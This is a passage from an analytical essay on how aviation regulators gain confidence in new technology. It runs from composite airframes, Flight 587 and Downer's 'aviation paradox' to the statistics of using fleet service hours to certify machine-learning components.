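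The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) used existing aircraft as the standard for the crash condition. At vertical speeds of up to 30 feet per second, the 787 had to do about as well as a metal wide-body at keeping seats and overhead bins attached, limiting the forces on people, preserving the space around them and leaving the exits usable. A member of the public asked the FAA to require a drop test of a fuselage section. The FAA declined because a combination of tests and analysis could yield more data than a single test. Boeing dropped a section anyway and used the result to validate its calculations for the other conditions.

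The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2014) similarly set requirements for the A350's composite fuel tanks in a fire after a crash. In January 2024 an A350 landing at Tokyo hit a coastguard aircraft and caught fire. Five of the six people in the smaller aircraft died, but all 379 on the A350 escaped before the fire destroyed it. Their escape is encouraging evidence about the fire risk that had worried the FAA, although one evacuation does not test every kind of crash fire.

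### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 lost its composite fin soon after leaving New York and crashed, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. No airliner had previously lost a major composite part in flight, and it was reasonable to suspect the material.

The NTSB presentation *Composite Materials and Wreckage Examination* (2004) reported that the fin had been made as expected and showed no sign of earlier damage. After the aircraft met turbulence from another airliner's wake, the first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth. The fin swung from side to side until the load on it was about twice limit load, well above the ultimate load of 1.5 times limit load. One of the lugs holding the fin to the fuselage then broke. The board concluded that the fin performed in a manner "consistent with its design and certification"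 (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022).

The strength was therefore adequate, but the rules had not required designers to allow for a pilot who repeatedly reversed the rudder. The airline's training had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll. In 2022, the FAA added a rule on rudder reversals, 21 years after the accident. Flight 587 is only weak evidence against composites. The problem, as with the Electra, was a load case that nobody had thought to include.

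### Downer's argument

John Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that engineers know airliners are reliable mainly from accidents and service records like these. He starts from the fact that nobody can test a system for a billion hours. Engineers instead test parts separately and multiply their failure rates, assuming that redundant parts fail independently.

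But every test is a substitute for real service, and somebody has to judge whether it resembles service in all the ways that matter. Downer calls this the problem of relevance. There is no complete list of differences to check. For most products an occasional misjudgement is tolerable, but at very low failure rates it dominates everything else. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a test programme left out something that causes a catastrophe every million hours. That doubt alone contributes

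0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which uses up the entire allowance for a catastrophic failure condition.

By this reasoning, predictions of extreme reliability should often be wrong, yet airliners meet them. Downer explains this through two industry habits. "Recursive practice" means investigating failures and correcting designs in response. "Design stability" means changing designs slowly, so that lessons from old aircraft still apply to new ones. Much of the knowledge comes from service, although the formal calculations get the credit. Downer concludes that success with airliners is no reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up the same service record.

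In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the Aloha 737 that lost part of its roof to argue that some accidents happen because engineers reasonably believed something false, and that these accidents should be more common in highly innovative designs. The Comet is an even clearer example, since De Havilland had good reasons to trust its cabin and was wrong.

### What the composite airliners add

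Testing and analysis have had successes that Downer's appeal to design stability does not explain. In May 2009, Boeing bent the wings of its 787 static test airframe in what should have been a routine limit-load test. Sampson (2026) reports in *The debrief* that the wing did not behave as the engineers' model had predicted. No 787 had yet flown, so Boeing could correct the structure before it carried anyone. The designers of the NASA tailplane correctly predicted its moisture content 18 years ahead.

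The 787 is a harder case for Downer. A mostly composite airliner was a large step, so the argument suggests that it would have some unpleasant structural surprises in its early years. The best-known 787 crash, at Ahmedabad in June 2025, killed 260 people. The investigators' preliminary report described both engines losing power after their fuel switches moved to cut-off, and described no structural failure. The type has had manufacturing faults. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) ordered inspections of the forward pressure bulkhead because of excessive gaps between parts and excessive force used to pull parts together, but these faults came from poor assembly rather than unknown behavior of the composite.

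Downer has two answers available. The step was smaller than it looks, because airlines had flown composite tails for 23 years and spoilers for 38. Downer (2023) takes up composites as a test of the idea of design stability. The other answer is statistical. If 1,000 aircraft average 4,000 hours a year for ten years, they fly 40 million hours. With no structural catastrophe in that time, one can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below

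3 ÷ 40,000,000 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The true rate could be dozens of times higher than 10⁻⁹ without anyone noticing. The oldest aircraft are also only about 15 years old, and some problems, such as the corroded spoilers, depend on age.

The Boeing 787 used lithium-ion batteries, a type with little history on large airliners. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries did so within ten days, and regulators grounded the aircraft. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two such events in 100,000 hours would have been about one in 20,000.

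Boeing analysed and tested the batteries as well as the wings, and the same regulators reviewed both. One difference is that engineers had learned from decades of service how composites fail, so they had a better idea of what to test on the wings. This supports a moderate version of Downer's view, in which tests can justify confidence in a new structure, but their relevance depends heavily on earlier service experience with something similar.

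### Where learned components have started

Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, a small network that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, is the nearest equivalent to the 737 spoilers. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins chose it as a trial. At assurance level D, the company and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirement on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

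Bezzecchi and colleagues report no flying hours for the adviser, and its approved issue paper does not count as service experience. The FAA intends to continue step by step, starting with advisory functions and gaining early experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

EASA initially excludes learned components from levels A and B, partly because there are no accepted assurance methods and partly because there is little operational experience. It intends to revisit the restriction as methods improve. The first issue of the joint standard will also stop at level C. The experience requirement is somewhat circular, since nobody can gain experience with learned components at level A while regulators exclude them. Composites once had the same problem, and manufacturers solved it by flying the material in parts whose failure would do little harm.

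Progress towards approvals has been slower than the industry hoped. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025, but Ryan's report from EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes demonstrations and unfinished rules and mentions no approved component. The ten systems on show, chosen from 50 entries, included a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options. Its maker stressed that the pilot still decides. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies had agreed in June to harmonise their approval of new technologies, speed up the introduction of automated cockpit functions and use more operational data in writing rules.

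### What carries over to a more critical role

Engineers could apply what they learned about moisture in a spoiler to a tailplane made of the same laminate. Experience with a network that suggests cruise altitudes would transfer less well to one that finds runways, because the two share no training data, sensors or task. Years of good altitude suggestions would show that Collins can move a network onto aircraft hardware, keep records and handle updates, and would give regulators practice. But they would provide almost no evidence of how often the runway-finding network mistakes a taxiway for a runway.

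Service experience is more useful as evidence if a company later puts the same frozen network into a more critical role. For example, a network that finds the runway might only display its answer for some years, and later steer the aircraft. Every answer recorded in the first period is then evidence of how the network will perform in the second, as long as the inputs stay similar. They may not, because a network that steers the aircraft affects which images it receives next.

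A safety record from the period when pilots check the network's answers is weak evidence that the network can steer safely without them. Suppose the network gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 flight hours, pilots catch 99.9 per cent of these answers, and each one they miss causes an accident. That is one accident every 10 million hours on average. A fleet that flies 1.5 million hours has an 86 per cent chance of having no accident, and its operators might feel ready to let the network steer. Over the next 1.5 million hours, with nobody checking, it would give about 150 dangerous answers. The accident record reflects the pilots and the network together, so a regulator needs a count of the network's wrong answers, including those that did no harm.

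### How many hours a fleet can supply

The rule that a failure rate of λ requires 3 ÷ λ hours of failure-free testing also applies to hours in service. The table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and that the component never fails. The largest fleet in the table is roughly the size of the world's airliner fleet.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Hours needed | 500 aircraft | 5,000 aircraft | 25,000 aircraft |
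|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 weeks | 1 week | 1.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 20 years | 2 years | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 2,000 years | 200 years | 40 years |

Service experience could therefore provide good statistical evidence for level C within months, and for level B if the fleet is very large, but for level A it would take too long to be useful.

These figures count every flight hour, but an hour is evidence of reliability only if someone would have noticed and reported a failure. A pilot who gets a poor altitude suggestion will probably ignore it without reporting it. If crews report one bad suggestion in 50, then 1.5 million hours without a report are equivalent to only 30,000 hours without a failure, and the failure rate they support rises from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour.

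The cruise-level adviser's network replaced a conventional calculation, so engineers could check it simply by recording its inputs in flight, running them through the old calculation on the ground and counting the disagreements. A camera network has no such reference, so its developers would have to compare its answers with surveyed runway positions or pay people to check the images.

Large fleets accumulate flight hours much faster than they encounter new conditions. With 5,000 aircraft, a component reaches 30 million hours in two years, but it has been through only two winters, and no camera lens on board is more than two years old. A programme like that would have missed the spoilers' corrosion. NASA spread its parts among airlines with different climates and routes and kept some flying for 15 years, which is a sensible model for a trial of learned components too.

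Pilots may also keep the hardest cases out of the data. If crews switch an adviser off in thick fog, its record covers only easier weather, however long it grows. The FAA's warning that the worst impacts on a composite may not have happened yet also applies to learned components. A network could have a fatal weakness in a combination of conditions that arises once in ten million flight hours. A fleet of 500 aircraft would operate for nearly seven years, on average, before first encountering those conditions.

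### Updates and new conditions

An airliner's wing stays much the same for decades, and its hours keep adding up. Developers may want to retrain a network every year. If a regulator treats each version as new, a fleet of 500 aircraft gives each one at most 1.5 million hours, which supports a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The programme could run for 30 years without supporting a lower one. Monthly updates would leave 125,000 hours per version and a rate of

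3 ÷ 125,000 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is not good enough even for level C.

When an update corrects one fault and leaves nearly every answer unchanged, a regulator could allow partial credit for earlier service instead of starting again from zero. For strict targets, however, a little doubt is enough to remove that credit. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and a component meets it. An assessor is 99.9 per cent sure that an update did no harm, but thinks that otherwise the new rate would be 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the same doubt would hardly matter. Frequent updates are therefore compatible with modest reliability claims, but anyone who wants service credit towards stricter targets has a strong reason not to change the network.

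New operating conditions reduce the credit even when the network stays the same. If 2 per cent of a fleet's 1.5 million failure-free hours were in heavy rain, the component has proved itself in rain for only 30,000 hours. An airline that flies in heavy rain 40 per cent of the time can then claim a rate of no better than

0.40 × 3 ÷ 30,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 20 times the fleet's figure. The airline could use the full record only with some independent reason to think that rain makes no difference.

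### Watching for changes in service

EASA wants applicants to record data from AI systems so that operators can monitor safe use, developers can keep assessing safety, and investigators can reconstruct accidents. How quickly monitoring reveals a problem depends on how common the failure is. In a fleet of 500 aircraft, an error that occurs once in 10,000 hours turns up about three times a week. If a new pattern of runway lights makes that error ten times as frequent, somebody should notice the nearly 30 cases a week almost at once. An error that goes from once in ten million hours to once in a million will still appear only about every eight months.

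Engineers can deal with a known fault faster in a network than in an airframe. The FAA directive on the 787's bulkheads requires inspectors to examine each affected aircraft in detail, inside and out. With a learned component, engineers can search the whole fleet's recorded images for similar inputs, run them through a corrected network and see where its outputs differ, perhaps in a day. They can do this only if someone decided in advance to store the images, which take up far more space than a log of the network's outputs.
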